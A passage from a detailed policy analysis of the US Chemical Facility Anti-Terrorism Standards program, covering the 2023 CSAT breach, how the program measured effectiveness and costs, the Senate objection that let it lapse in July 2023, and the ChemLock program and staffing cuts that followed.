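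CISA (2024) did not formally notify facilities until June 20, almost five months after it detected the intrusion. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* describes this notice as the agency's first official disclosure. In a letter to individuals the same day, CISA warned that the accounts of people authorized to handle CVI were also at risk. Investigators may have needed much of that time, but owners whose alarm layouts might have been exposed would have wanted to know in January.

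CISA also had trouble reaching the people whose names employers had submitted for terrorist vetting. GAO puts their number at about 500,000. CISA had no authority to collect their addresses and had not done so. It asked facilities to pass on a template letter or send CISA the contact details, but facilities could decline to do either. Collecting less data had limited what the intruder could take, but it also meant that CISA could not warn the people affected directly.

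CISA offered 18 months of identity protection to people who had gone through vetting between December 2015 and July 2023. It had less to offer the facilities. It encouraged them to maintain their security measures and advised their staff to change any reused passwords. If someone might have read a plant's security plan, the plant may have to move cameras or change how it guards a building, which is harder than watching a bank account for fraud. CISA could not require any plant to make such changes because the program had lapsed.

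### Whether the regulator needs to keep the plans

CFATS rules required DHS to destroy CVI once it no longer needed it, subject to federal law on preserving records of government decisions. CISA would have needed the plans again if Congress had renewed the program, but it could have moved them to an offline archive in the meantime. This would have made little difference to the facilities, which could not be inspected anyway, and would have left much less for an intruder to find.

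A regulator designing a new program could go further and hold less information from the beginning.

| Approach | What an intruder could find at the regulator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all plans in one online system | Every plan | The risk of losing them all at once |
| Split the records between separate systems, some offline | Part of the collection | Slower reviews and more systems to maintain |
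| Delete each plan after approving it | Plans still under review | Inspectors and auditors depend on the facility's copy |
| Read plans at the site and keep no copy | Decisions and inspectors' notes | Harder to compare sites or prove what a plan promised |

Separate storage hampers the regulator least, since it keeps all its evidence. CISA's separate controls for each application were a limited form of this. The regulator could also remove facilities' names from their plans and store the list matching names to plans elsewhere, but readers could still identify a chlorine plant from a plan that places it beside a particular river bend.

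How much deletion helps depends on how quickly the regulator works. Suppose 3,200 facilities each submit a plan once every ten years, spread evenly, and each review takes six months. The regulator would then hold this many plans at a time:

3,200 ÷ 10 × 0.5 = 160

If the regulator deleted each plan after approving it, an intruder would find 5 percent of the plans instead of all of them, assuming the program was running smoothly. During the CFATS backlog, nearly every plan was still awaiting approval, so deletion after approval would have protected almost none of them.

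Having inspectors read plans at the site would remove the need for a central collection, but it would probably make decisions less consistent. An inspector working alone would not have the range of knowledge of DHS's review teams, and could not easily look up what DHS had accepted at other sites. Representatives of three of the 11 trade associations GAO interviewed in 2018 already complained that inspectors applied the standards inconsistently. DHS attributed this to the flexibility of the standards and the differences between sites. That explanation is plausible, but a regulator without copies of the plans would find it hard to tell a justified difference from an arbitrary one.

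A regulator that kept no copies of security plans would also have weaker evidence against a facility that did not follow its plan. At one site that DHS ordered to correct violations, the plan listed a chain-link fence and a gate alarm, and inspectors found neither. If the owner had held the only copy, they could have deleted both items before the inspectors arrived. A regulator can prevent this by keeping a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short string that no longer matches if anyone edits the document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan's contents, but it cannot be used to restore a plan that the owner has lost.

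Auditors also need the regulator's records. GAO sampled DHS's files to estimate how many facilities had chemicals missing from local inventories, which it could not have done if each facility had kept its own files. In 2026, GAO could not use the old inspection and enforcement data because CISA no longer maintained them in a way that ensured their quality. A regulator could avoid much of this loss by maintaining reliable records of inspection dates, violations and penalties after it deletes the plans. An attacker who obtained those records could learn which sites had once been slow to fix a problem, but not where their cameras are.

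## Whether the program improved security, and what it cost

CFATS was supposed to make successful attacks on chemical facilities less likely, but nobody measured whether it did. Attacks that were deterred leave no trace, and successful ones are so rare that even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the program worked. Suppose the country would suffer one successful attack every 20 years on average without the program, and the program halved that rate. The chance of going 16 years without an attack would be about 45 percent without the program and 67 percent with it, so a clean record would be unsurprising either way.

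### What DHS could count

DHS mostly counted its own work. By November 2020, according to CISA's *CFATS Monthly Statistics* (2020), inspectors had carried out 4,283 authorization inspections, 6,701 compliance inspections and 8,284 compliance assistance visits. CISA's *Celebrating the 15th Anniversary of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Program* credited the program with "tens of thousands of security measures". These figures show that the program was busy, but they don't show whether it made facilities more secure, since even a camera that nobody watches counts as a security measure.

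DHS apparently recorded only the most serious cases as noncompliance, so the high compliance rate reflects the department's leniency as much as the state of the sites. GAO reported in 2018 that less than 1 percent of compliance inspections in fiscal years 2014 to 2017 had ended with DHS finding a facility noncompliant. But GAO had earlier found 34 facilities behind on promised measures among the first 69 inspections it analyzed. Those 34 alone would be 1.2 percent of the 2,828 inspections in that period.

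DHS had no better data largely because CFATS worked in practice as management-based regulation. The statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program*, required each high-risk facility to submit an assessment and carry out a plan, so DHS collected a lot of information about plans and very little about outcomes.

The watchlist check came closest to producing a countable result. CISA officials told GAO that over the life of the program, the check had identified people on the terrorist watchlist. It was also cheap, at roughly a dollar per person per year. CISA committed about $500,000 a year to it and was vetting about 500,000 people when the program ended. A match gave the government a warning that no employer could have produced alone, though it did not show that the person was planning an attack.

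### The 60 percent claim

DHS's best-known evidence that CFATS worked was a percentage increase in facilities' security. In September 2019 David Wulf, who led chemical security at CISA, told lawmakers that facilities on average achieved "a 55% increase" in overall security because of the program, according to The Washington Times (2019). By August 2023 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, was crediting it with improving the security posture of high-risk facilities by 60 percent, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, also used the 60 percent figure, but its *By the Numbers* (2024) applies it to "security measures" at regulated facilities, which sounds like a count of items such as fences and cameras.

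The number probably comes from a scoring system that DHS began developing in 2016. According to GAO, reviewers gave a numerical value to each answer in a facility's site security plan. A plan had to state, for example, whether the site had a perimeter fence and whether it was chain-link, metal or vinyl, and each type earned a different value. DHS grouped the values under five headings (detection, delay, response, cyber security and security management) and combined them into one score. It scored a facility's first plan and then the version it approved. In fiscal year 2019, DHS began reporting the average percentage increase between the two scores.

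Suppose DHS simply added the five scores, and a facility improved like this:

| Heading | First plan | Approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 18 |
| Delay | 10 | 17 |
| Response | 10 | 15 |
| Cyber security | 10 | 10 |
| Security management | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 80 |

The score has risen by 60 percent, but an attacker who comes in through the network faces the same defenses as before. The score could also understate an improvement. A plant that assigns someone to watch a previously unmonitored alarm may gain only a few points but become much more likely to stop a thief.

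The percentage is also less reliable because DHS compared a facility's approved plan with its first plan, not with the site before the program existed. If an owner built a fence in 2008 to prepare for the rules, the first plan would have listed it, and it would not have counted as an improvement under CFATS. But an owner who forgot to mention an old fence, and added it to the plan after an inspector's visit, would have raised the score without making the site any safer. This probably happened fairly often. Wulf's testimony, *The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2019), describes inspectors making sure that facilities "take credit for existing measures", which was sensible help for the owners.

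The score also did not show what would have happened without CFATS. Companies might have bought better cameras anyway as prices fell, or improved security under pressure from insurers and customers. DHS would have needed a comparison group to separate the program's effect from these influences.

From 2012 to about 2016, DHS arguably had a chance to compare facilities with and without approved plans, because its backlog left some waiting while others were approved. It could have hired testers to try to enter a random sample of sites from both groups, all in the same tier, and compared how far they got. The comparison would have been imperfect, because waiting facilities were also improving their security and DHS did not choose the order of approval at random. It would still have come closer to measuring an attacker's chance of success.

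### GAO's request for a better measure

In 2018 GAO recommended that DHS include vulnerability in the score, so that DHS could estimate how much harder the program had made facilities to attack. GAO suggested setting a baseline when DHS first reviewed a plan and then tracking the improvements that inspectors could document. DHS officials had told GAO that the scoring method was meant to measure the increase in security due to CFATS, not the reduction in risk.

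DHS agreed with the recommendation but called it difficult, because it would probably have to revise the regulation's description of vulnerability assessments and its tools for collecting them, which could burden both companies and the government. DHS also argued that its planned score would already show the program's effect on vulnerability "by extension". A year later Wulf told Congress that DHS had developed and begun reporting "a risk reduction metric", which was apparently the same score under a more ambitious name.

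In May 2021 DHS added that it adjusted the average whenever it reapproved a plan, including when an inspection had revealed the need for changes. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation as implemented. The clarification answers part of the criticism, because inspectors' findings could now affect the score. But GAO had asked for a measure of vulnerability, and DHS was still scoring plans. The program's end in 2023 offered another chance to compare security with and without the rules, but CISA officials told GAO that, as of June 2026, the agency had not assessed the effects on the sector.

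### Facilities that gave up their chemicals

By September 2012, more than 2,700 facilities had left the program after they eliminated, reduced or otherwise modified their chemical holdings and were no longer high-risk, according to NPPD (2012), the DHS directorate that then ran CFATS. By comparison, roughly 4,400 facilities were still classed as high-risk a few months later. Security Magazine's *Measuring Industry Progress After CFATS* claims that these departures "undoubtedly made America safer".

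There is a good case for that view, because the change was actually made rather than only written into a plan, and it protects neighbors from accidents as well as attacks.

"Undoubtedly" is too strong, though. Suppose a site holding 10,500 pounds of anhydrous ammonia sells 1,000 pounds and falls below the 10,000-pound threshold. It now holds about 10 percent less ammonia but no longer has to maintain any security under CFATS. If the program had halved an attacker's chance of success there, and the owner lets the security lapse, the expected harm rises by about 80 percent. A site that replaces its ammonia with something harmless reduces the danger to its neighbors far more, but DHS counts the two sites equally in its total.

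As with the farm-supply depot, some of the danger may also have moved elsewhere. Moving a chemical can still help. If a company splits 12,000 pounds of ammonia evenly between two depots, the worst possible release from either one is half as large, even though the total amount is the same. To work out the net effect, DHS would have had to record what each facility removed, what it used instead and where the old stock went.

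It is also hard to say how many facilities changed because of CFATS. Companies drop chemicals for commercial reasons, and some close. Wulf said he was "pretty certain" that closures among facilities evaluated under CFATS were unrelated to the program, according to The Washington Times. Official counts also differ widely. The Congressional Research Service counted hundreds in 2019, not thousands, presumably because it used a narrower definition. Neither count should include facilities that left when DHS corrected or replaced its ranking formula, since nothing at those sites had to change.

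### What companies paid

The program's costs are better documented than its benefits. In 2007, before the program began, DHS estimated what it would cost companies over ten years. CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the 2007 Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, published in June 2020, replaced the old assumptions with data from the program's first decade. This lowered the total from $9.8 billion to $1.7 billion, a drop of 83 percent. Both figures are in 2017 dollars and discounted at 7 percent a year, which gives less weight to later costs.

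| Cost to companies over ten years | 2007 estimate, $ million | 2020 analysis, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | 6,126 | 112 |
| Site security officers' time | 2,322 | 953 |
| Personnel and readiness | 977 | 458 |
| Filing through CSAT | 401 | 115 |
| Inspections, audits and other work on approved plans | 12 | 8 |
| Recordkeeping and requests to DHS | None listed | 37 |
| Total | 9,838 | 1,682 |

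The 2007 estimate was too high partly because DHS expected to cover 5,000 high-risk facilities, but the analysis counted 3,216. DHS had also assumed that 62 percent of them would be in the program because someone might release a chemical on site, but the actual share was 24 percent. Facilities with a release risk cost more to secure than those with a theft risk. Correcting only the number and mix of facilities lowers the estimate from $14.6 billion to $10.1 billion before discounting.

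DHS made a larger error in estimating the cost of security measures. Correcting only that error lowers the same $14.6 billion estimate to $5.8 billion. The two reductions overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. Many facilities already had fences or alarms, and others met the standards for less than DHS had expected. In 2007 DHS did not know what the cheapest adequate measures would be, so it assumed expensive ones.

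The cost for each facility fell by less than the total, because the total also reflects the smaller number of facilities.

| Average cost per facility over ten years | 2007 estimate, $ thousand | 2020 analysis, $ thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 7,003 | 1,389 |
| Tier 2 | 4,591 | 1,198 |
| Tier 3 | 1,715 | 418 |
| Tier 4 | 601 | 422 |
| All high-risk facilities | 1,656 | 487 |
| Facilities that only had to report | 3.6 | 3.3 |

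Some of the fall may be an artifact of the method. The analysis estimated spending on security measures from the improvements facilities promised in their approved plans. A fence that an owner built in 2008, expecting the rules to require it, would probably appear in the plan as an existing measure and not count as a cost of CFATS. CISA acknowledged that it could not tell whether companies had installed their earlier measures in the normal course of business or in anticipation of the program. If many companies acted in anticipation, the analysis understates both what CFATS cost and what it achieved.

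The analysis also leaves out the government's costs. DHS spent $442 million in the program's first six fiscal years, or about $74 million a year. At that rate, a decade would have cost taxpayers roughly $740 million before discounting, a substantial addition to what companies paid.

The hypothetical attack at the start of this account cost a firm and its neighbors $5.2 billion. To justify the $1.7 billion that companies paid, CFATS would have had to prevent about one such attack every three decades. At the 2007 estimate of $9.8 billion, it would have had to prevent almost two per decade. The lower cost makes the program much easier to defend, but no available evidence can show whether CFATS prevented attacks at the lower rate or prevented any at all.

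Spread over 3,216 facilities, $112 million is about $35,000 each over ten years, which would not pay for much equipment. If security really rose by 60 percent, most of the gain must have come from cheap equipment, or from staff, training and procedures, where companies spent far more. That is possible, since a trained guard who follows a good procedure may improve security more than a new wall. Much of the increase in scores may also have come from better descriptions of existing security.

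### Small firms and overlapping programs

In 2012 the trade group SOCMA testified that poor implementation of CFATS had created compliance burdens for small manufacturers, according to a press release listed in SEJ's *DHS Undersecretary Defends CFATS Progress* (2012). But the American Chemistry Council, a larger industry group, argues in *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* that the tiers reduced regulatory burdens, which it considers especially important for small businesses. It classes 94 percent of firms in the US chemical industry as small.

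The cost data support this defense only partly. A Tier 4 facility paid less than a third as much as a Tier 1 facility, but slightly more than one in Tier 3. Staff time made up most of the cost, and a small site needed someone in charge of security whatever its tier. The tiers also reflected danger rather than the size of the business, so a small company with a very toxic gas could be in Tier 1 and a large manufacturer's site in Tier 4. Roughly $42,000 a year is a minor expense for a large company but can be a serious one for a firm with a dozen employees.

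In January 2021 GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programs for chemical safety or security. It found that each had requirements or guidance that generally aligned with at least half of the eighteen CFATS standards, and that at least 550 of the 3,300 CFATS facilities were subject to one or more of these programs. GAO concluded that facilities might be preparing the same information more than once. CFATS allowed them to reuse information from other programs but, as the news site HSToday reported, its guidance did not specify what they could reuse.

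This was a fair criticism, and fixing it would have cost little. ASIS International's *Discrepancies in Security Regulations Pose Risks to Critical Infrastructure* lists GAO's proposed remedies, including identifying the facilities covered by more than one program and publishing the actions commonly accepted under several of them. But the savings would have been small. Filing through CSAT accounted for about 7 percent of companies' costs, and only 550 facilities, about one in six, were known to be covered by another of these programs. If filing costs were spread evenly, eliminating them at those facilities would have saved companies little more than 1 percent of the program's total cost. Ending duplicated training or audits might have saved more.

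Overlap is also a weak argument for abolishing CFATS. Five of every six facilities were not known to be in any of the other programs, and a requirement that covers only half the standards cannot replace CFATS.

### Safer chemicals, water plants and workers

Labor and environmental groups complained that CFATS required too little. Many wanted the government to make facilities consider or adopt safer substitutes, such as a liquid disinfectant in place of chlorine gas. The facilities that left the program partly support this view, because they show that many owners could change their chemical holdings when they had a reason to. Facilities that stayed had a weaker reason, since they could satisfy DHS by guarding the chemical well.

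Opponents could argue that rules are hard to write for so many different processes, and that a substitute may bring its own dangers, such as a higher risk of fire, or spoil the product. These are good arguments against requiring a particular substitute, but weaker ones against requiring each owner to study the alternatives and explain the choice. That requirement would have fit easily into a program that already required assessments and plans. However, an owner who did not want to change could still have written a perfunctory study, and DHS would have needed chemical engineers to recognize it.

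The exemption for water plants is harder to defend. GAO noted in 2020 that public water facilities may use large quantities of chlorine. According to HSToday, the country has about 150,000 public water systems and more than 25,000 wastewater treatment facilities. Most are presumably too small to interest a terrorist, so DHS's estimate of 6,000 high-risk sites is a better measure of the gap.

The usual defense of the exemptions was that EPA already regulated these sites. GAO found that some exempt facilities faced other requirements or guidance similar to at least half of the CFATS standards. But guidance is not binding, and leaders at DHS and EPA acknowledged that the security requirements differed. HSToday reported that they had not assessed how large the resulting gaps might be.

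GAO recommended that the two agencies assess the potential gaps, and EPA objected. Code and Dagger's *Security 'Gaps' Feared in America's Dizzying Chemical Safety Bureaucracy* reports that a senior EPA official said his agency had already done this and had told Congress about the potential gaps as far back as the George W. Bush administration. If so, another assessment might have been redundant, but Congress had also left the exemption in place for more than a decade after learning of the problem, which strengthens the case against it. In the meantime, DHS contacted hundreds of exempt facilities about their vulnerabilities but could not make any of them improve.

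Workers had a narrower request. A witness for BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of labor unions and environmental groups, told a House committee that the law's wording on employee input was too generic. A manager could satisfy it by asking a worker to sign a finished security plan. The witness, a former firefighter, also wanted facilities to routinely give fire crews information and access. DHS could answer that its inspectors already checked whether sites had contacted the local fire department, but it had a weaker answer on employee input. Workers may know about problems that DHS would want to hear about before approving a plan, such as a gate that doesn't latch at night.

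### The case for flexibility

The American Chemistry Council argued mainly that CFATS let companies tailor security to their own sites. Wulf, speaking for DHS, made the same argument and added that inspectors helped facilities avoid unnecessary expense. The best evidence for this argument is the retrospective analysis, which showed that companies met the standards for a small fraction of what DHS had expected them to spend on equipment. CISA attributed this partly to companies' freedom to choose the most cost-effective measures.

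The same figures could also mean that the standards were undemanding. If most facilities needed few new measures to gain approval, either they were already well protected or DHS was willing to approve what it found. The penalties do not suggest a strict regulator. According to GAO, DHS fined four high-risk facilities a total of $38,691.88 between fiscal year 2015 and the summer of 2018, for failing to file a Top-Screen or submit a plan that it could approve. But DHS had spent months negotiating over individual plans, which it probably would not have done if it approved whatever facilities proposed. DHS did not test how well the approved measures worked, which would have helped to settle the question.

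Companies' support for CFATS is also ambiguous evidence of its value. At the 2019 hearing, industry executives asked Congress to extend the program, and Dow's chief security officer said an extension would provide "much-needed stability", according to The Washington Times. Firms rarely lobby to keep rules they consider pointless and expensive, but a large company that has already paid for its security gains little from repeal and may welcome a rule that makes its competitors pay too. Dow can also spread a security officer's salary over a large plant, which a small distributor cannot do.

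## How the program lapsed in 2023 and what has happened since

CFATS ended because its legal authority expired and Congress did not renew it. The House had voted almost unanimously for a bill to continue the program, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Authority with an end date

Section 550's three-year term suited a short statute that Congress could expect to replace with something more complete. Congress did not agree on a replacement until 2014, and it kept the program going through spending bills until then. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members wanted only to extend the authority, while others wanted to revise the rules and write more of them into law.

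This tied chemical security to unrelated fights over the budget. The authority expired on October 4, 2013, a few days into a government shutdown. In *Expiration of Chemical Security Requirements*, Waxman (2013) warned fellow House Democrats that no legally binding rules now protected chemical facilities from attack. Nextgov's *Lapse in Chemical Security Effort Cited as Another Reason to End Shutdown* (2013) reported that the program had stopped most operations before clearing its backlog of security plans. Congress restored the authority when it reopened the government, but only until mid-January.

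The main terms were as follows. The dates from 2019 on come from a list of authorizing laws that CISA published.

| What Congress passed | Authority then ran until |
|---|---|
| Section 550, October 2006 | October 4, 2009 |
| A series of spending bills | October 4, 2013, when it lapsed |
| Extension after the 2013 shutdown | January 15, 2014 |
| Further extension | October 4, 2014 |
| The program's own statute, December 2014 | January 2019 |
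| Extension act, January 18, 2019 | April 2020 |
| Pandemic relief law (the CARES Act), March 27, 2020 | July 23, 2020 |
| Extension act, July 22, 2020 | July 27, 2023 |

The 2014 act authorized CFATS for a longer term, but it also separated the program from the annual spending bills. Congress eventually has to pass those bills, so a program that depends on them usually comes back after a lapse. From 2014 on, Congress had to renew CFATS in a separate bill or attach the renewal to other legislation. It included an extension in the pandemic relief law in March 2020, then renewed the program again that July, one day before it was due to expire.

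According to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS and Congress* (2023), Congress had held no oversight hearing on CFATS since January 2021, in either the 117th or the 118th Congress. Sunsets are usually defended as a way to make Congress decide every few years whether a program deserves to continue, but that only works if somebody examines the program before the deadline.

### How the uncertainty affected investment

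Companies and officials had long complained that short extensions made it hard to plan. Murray (2023), who was then running CISA's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that CISA favored long renewals because facilities could project their security budgets years ahead when the program was stable. The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Welcomes Senate Bill to Save Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2023) made the same point in asking for "regulatory certainty".

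Neither offered figures on investments that companies had delayed or cancelled, and both wanted the program renewed, but their reasoning is sound. Suppose an owner has promised DHS to install a $100,000 alarm system by September, and the program's authority runs out in July. If the owner expects a 20 percent chance of a lapse and would cancel the project if one occurred, waiting until August saves $20,000 on average. The owner also risks almost nothing by waiting, since DHS rarely punished anyone for being late. An owner who buys the system in June may end up competing with new firms that never have to buy one if the program lapses.

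This uncertainty should discourage spending on equipment more than on staff, because an owner can stop paying a guard at any time but can't recover the money spent on a wall. In CISA's 2020 analysis, security measures such as walls and alarms made up only about 7 percent of what companies spent on the program, so the effect on total spending may have been modest, even if companies delayed some useful projects.

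Murray wrote that before the lapse CISA had been working on a proposed rule to strengthen the program's physical and cybersecurity standards. The lapse also stopped that work. By then, the DHS guidance that most needed replacing was fourteen years old.

### July 2023

By late June 2023, Senator Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, had introduced a five-year extension with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Only a shorter House extension advanced. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced it as H.R. 4470 on July 6, three weeks before the deadline.

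Her bill would have extended the authority to September 30, 2025, the last day of the federal fiscal year. Chemical Facility Security News pointed out that this date would have let Congress attach later extensions to spending bills again. On July 12 the House Homeland Security Committee changed the date to July 27, 2025, another midsummer deadline. The House passed the bill on July 25 by 409 to 1.

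The next afternoon Peters asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the House bill. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill immediately, without a recorded vote, as long as no senator objects. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, said he would agree if the Senate added a bill of his own. Peters refused, and Paul objected to the request.

One senator can't defeat a bill this way, but he can force its supporters to use the Senate's ordinary procedure, which can take days. They had one day, and the Senate was in the middle of working on its annual defense bill. Peters and a Republican cosponsor, James Lankford of Oklahoma, were still trying to reach a deal with Paul's office on Thursday, July 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. They didn't reach one, and the senators left for their August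 recess. On Friday, July 28, CISA announced that the authority had expired.

### Paul's reasons

Paul told the Senate that he favored standards against terrorism. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), he argued that companies had protected themselves before the government got involved. He said that the owner of a $100 million plant buys insurance, and the insurer requires a fence. He guessed that without CFATS the plants would all still have fences and barbed wire, because owners want to protect their investment.

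This argument works best for sabotage of an expensive plant. It is much weaker for theft. In early 2013, about 90 percent of high-risk facilities were in the program because of the risk of theft. If someone stole a ton of fertilizer from the farm-supply depot, the owner would lose little money, and the property insurer would have little reason to care what the thief did with it. Liability insurance could cover some of the harm to others, but only if a court held the depot responsible, and up to the policy's limit.

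Paul also objected that the Senate was rushing. His committee had jurisdiction over CFATS and had held no hearing on whether it worked. The complaint was fair, given how little DHS had measured. But Paul was the committee's ranking member, and Chemical Facility Security News suspected that Peters would have agreed to a hearing if Paul had asked for one earlier in the year.

Paul also objected to the program's cost, saying that the government was more than $31 trillion in debt and that compliance was expensive for companies and for DHS. He argued that large firms often like regulation because they can afford compliance officers and their smaller competitors can't. He added that GAO had found that much of the program duplicated other agencies' work. GAO did find overlap in its 2021 review, but could confirm it at only about one in six CFATS facilities.

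Paul wanted to add the Duplication Scoring Act, which would have required GAO to check new legislation for overlap with existing federal programs. He told the Senate that he would let CFATS continue, "even though I think it has many problems", if the Senate accepted the bill.

Chemical Facility Security News concluded that Paul didn't really oppose the extension and was using it as leverage, which it called a common tactic among senators with unpopular bills. His offer supports that reading, but his later conduct fits it less well. In January 2024, ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* quoted the head of the chemical distributors' association as saying it had heard from leaders in Congress that Paul had shown little interest in discussing CFATS at all. He may have wanted his own bill and also been content to see the program end.

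In a Bloomberg Government interview on the day the authority ran out, Paul predicted that "nobody will notice". He said companies had had 20 years to harden their sites and were not going to tear down their fences.

### The replies

Peters answered that his committee had approved Paul's bill earlier that year, but that several other committees had unresolved concerns about it. He said he would not let a security program expire over "a completely unrelated bill". Even if he had accepted Paul's offer, the House would still have had to approve the amended text.

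Peters also warned that, without the program, the roughly 3,300 covered facilities would no longer have to maintain their security and new high-risk sites would not have to invest in any. He was right about both. He overstated the effect on information sharing when he said that DHS would no longer be able to share information about specific terrorist threats to chemical facilities. According to GAO, CISA continued to give chemical companies intelligence bulletins and classified and unclassified briefings after the lapse.

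Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House committee, seemed surprised by Paul's objection and said, "that's not what we discussed." Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the Senate's failure "reprehensible" but blamed Green's side for starting work on the bill too late. A controversial bill needs more than three weeks to get through both chambers, so a single objection was always likely to stop this one.

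The trade groups mostly answered Paul's point about small firms. Eric Byer, the head of the distributors' association, told the regulatory news service 3E that 98 percent of the group's members were small businesses, and that they had valued being able to call CFATS staff with questions about security or the watchlist. Their support is better evidence against Paul than support from Dow or BASF, which his theory predicts. It doesn't fully answer him, because Byer's members were already in business and had paid to comply. Paul was also worried about firms that had never entered the market, which no trade association represents.

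Matt Fridley, who managed security at the large distributor Brenntag, partly agreed with Paul. He said in *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals* that a company of Brenntag's size would keep following its security plans, but he was less sure about companies under financial pressure.

### What stopped

CISA's inspectors learned on July 28 that they could no longer process reports or deal with emails about CFATS. The agency cancelled upcoming inspections and moved about 100 inspectors to voluntary work. It also lost the power to do the following:

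- require facilities to report their chemicals or file anything through CSAT;
- identify new high-risk facilities;
- make facilities carry out the security plans it had approved;
- check workers against the terrorist watchlist.

The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) also notes that guards could still look at workers' existing credentials, but CISA could no longer confirm that the credentials were valid.

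Over the following months CISA published several figures to show the harm from the lapse. Some describe the program's work before July 2023, and others are estimates of what happened afterward, when facilities no longer reported to anyone. The table uses Murray's figures and those on CISA's website, which Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) reproduced.

| Figure | Basis |
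|---|---|
| About 160 inspections a month | Average from CISA's records before the lapse |
| About 9,000 names a month checked against the watchlist | Average from CISA's records before the lapse |
| More than a third of inspections found security gaps | Share of past inspections |
| More than 90 percent of visits confirmed contact with local police and fire departments | Share of past visits |
| About 36,000 workers given access without a watchlist check in four months | Projection from the monthly average |
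| At least 200 facilities newly holding dangerous chemicals after four months | Estimate |
| Hundreds of security gaps unidentified after four months | Projection from past inspections |

The projection of missed security gaps is easy to reproduce:

160 inspections × 4 months × 1/3 ≈ 213

The figure for workers is 9,000 multiplied by four. HSToday's *CFATS Expiration* gives 41,000 for what it also describes as roughly four months, and puts the number of new facilities at 180 rather than 200. The 41,000 probably comes from multiplying a daily average of 300 names by about 137 days. The discrepancies are small, but they show that CISA was extending old averages without new observations. It had no way to count the new facilities, because the duty to report had ended with the program. The estimate of 200 also does not show how many facilities got rid of their chemicals in the same four months.

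Murray also claimed that, given the program's past results, CISA "likely would have identified" someone with possible terrorist ties during those four months. This can now be tested because DHS has since given the total number of matches. In a letter that GAO published in September 2026, the department said it had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the terrorist watchlist.

The checks ran for about 91 months, so CISA found a match every seven months on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one in four months is about 43 percent. But the program checked far fewer people before 2019, when it extended the checks to Tiers 3 and 4, so a rate per person is probably fairer:

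36,000 × 13 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 0.94 expected matches

That gives a chance of about 61 percent, which makes "likely" defensible. If both rates had held until September 2026, CISA would have missed between five and nine matches since the lapse, though the government may have been watching some of these people anyway. The checks had cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 for each match.

### ChemLock

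After July 2023, the main service CISA offered chemical facilities was ChemLock, which was free and voluntary. CISA had started it as a pilot in 2021 and expanded it after the lapse. Any facility with dangerous chemicals could ask for an assessment of its site, training for its staff, or an exercise in which managers talk through an imagined attack. CISA also published ChemLock guidance and fact sheets.

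ChemLock could reach sites that CFATS had never covered, and owners could discuss their weaknesses without fear of a penalty. But an owner who ignored the advice faced no consequences, and the owners with the worst security were probably the least likely to invite an inspector. ChemLock also offered no watchlist checks. Murray called it a complement to CFATS and "in no way a replacement".

The lapse moved inspectors into voluntary work, and two years later the Trump administration proposed abolishing that work too. Its proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 cut $40.0 million and 178 positions from chemical security and eliminated ChemLock, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026). The budget document gave the end of CFATS as one of its reasons.

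GAO found that CISA had cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments but still offered training and cybersecurity guidance. The number of people actively working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, which was a quarter of the authorized positions. CISA's remaining authority over the chemical industry was mostly advisory, and it had lost many of the people with the expertise to advise.

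Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One described an illegal campfire that had spread to its perimeter fence. Its CISA contact had quickly brought together the police, firefighters, a hazardous-materials team, social services and the railroad that owned the land next door. The company said it would not have known how to do this itself. CFATS inspectors had built these relationships during routine visits, and few small firms have anyone whose job is to rebuild them.

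The rest of the agency shrank too. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* reports that CISA's total staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December. It is unclear whether the agency will keep shrinking. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would remove nearly 900 more positions, but the Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress in June 2026 that he wanted to recruit about 600 people.

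### The attempts to bring it back

In the summer of 2023, security experts expected Congress to renew the program that autumn, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. Senators had a second bill, S. 2499, to consider when they returned from recess, and a White House official called renewal one of the administration's highest legislative priorities.

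Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023) was more pessimistic, and its reasons have held up well. It predicted that spending bills and the defense bill would fill Congress's autumn. It also predicted that the longer Congress waited, the more members would want to change the program before restarting it, and that every change would bring new opponents. After the deadline, supporters had to persuade Congress to create a regulatory program rather than just leave an existing one in place.

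Congress has not restored CFATS (CBRNE Central, *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*), though the chemical industry has kept asking it to. In September 2025, the president of the American Chemistry Council called for the program's return, arguing that private programs could not fill the gap (Jahn (2025), *America Can’t Afford Chemical Security Gaps*). By then, Paul chaired the Senate committee that would have to consider any such bill. By January 2026, even Chemical Facility Security News, which had followed the program closely for years, said that reviving it would be difficult and suggested that Congress authorize an improved voluntary ChemLock.

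### The study that Congress asked for

On the day the program expired, Green said he had asked GAO to study what might happen if it ended, and added, "I guess we'll find out this way."

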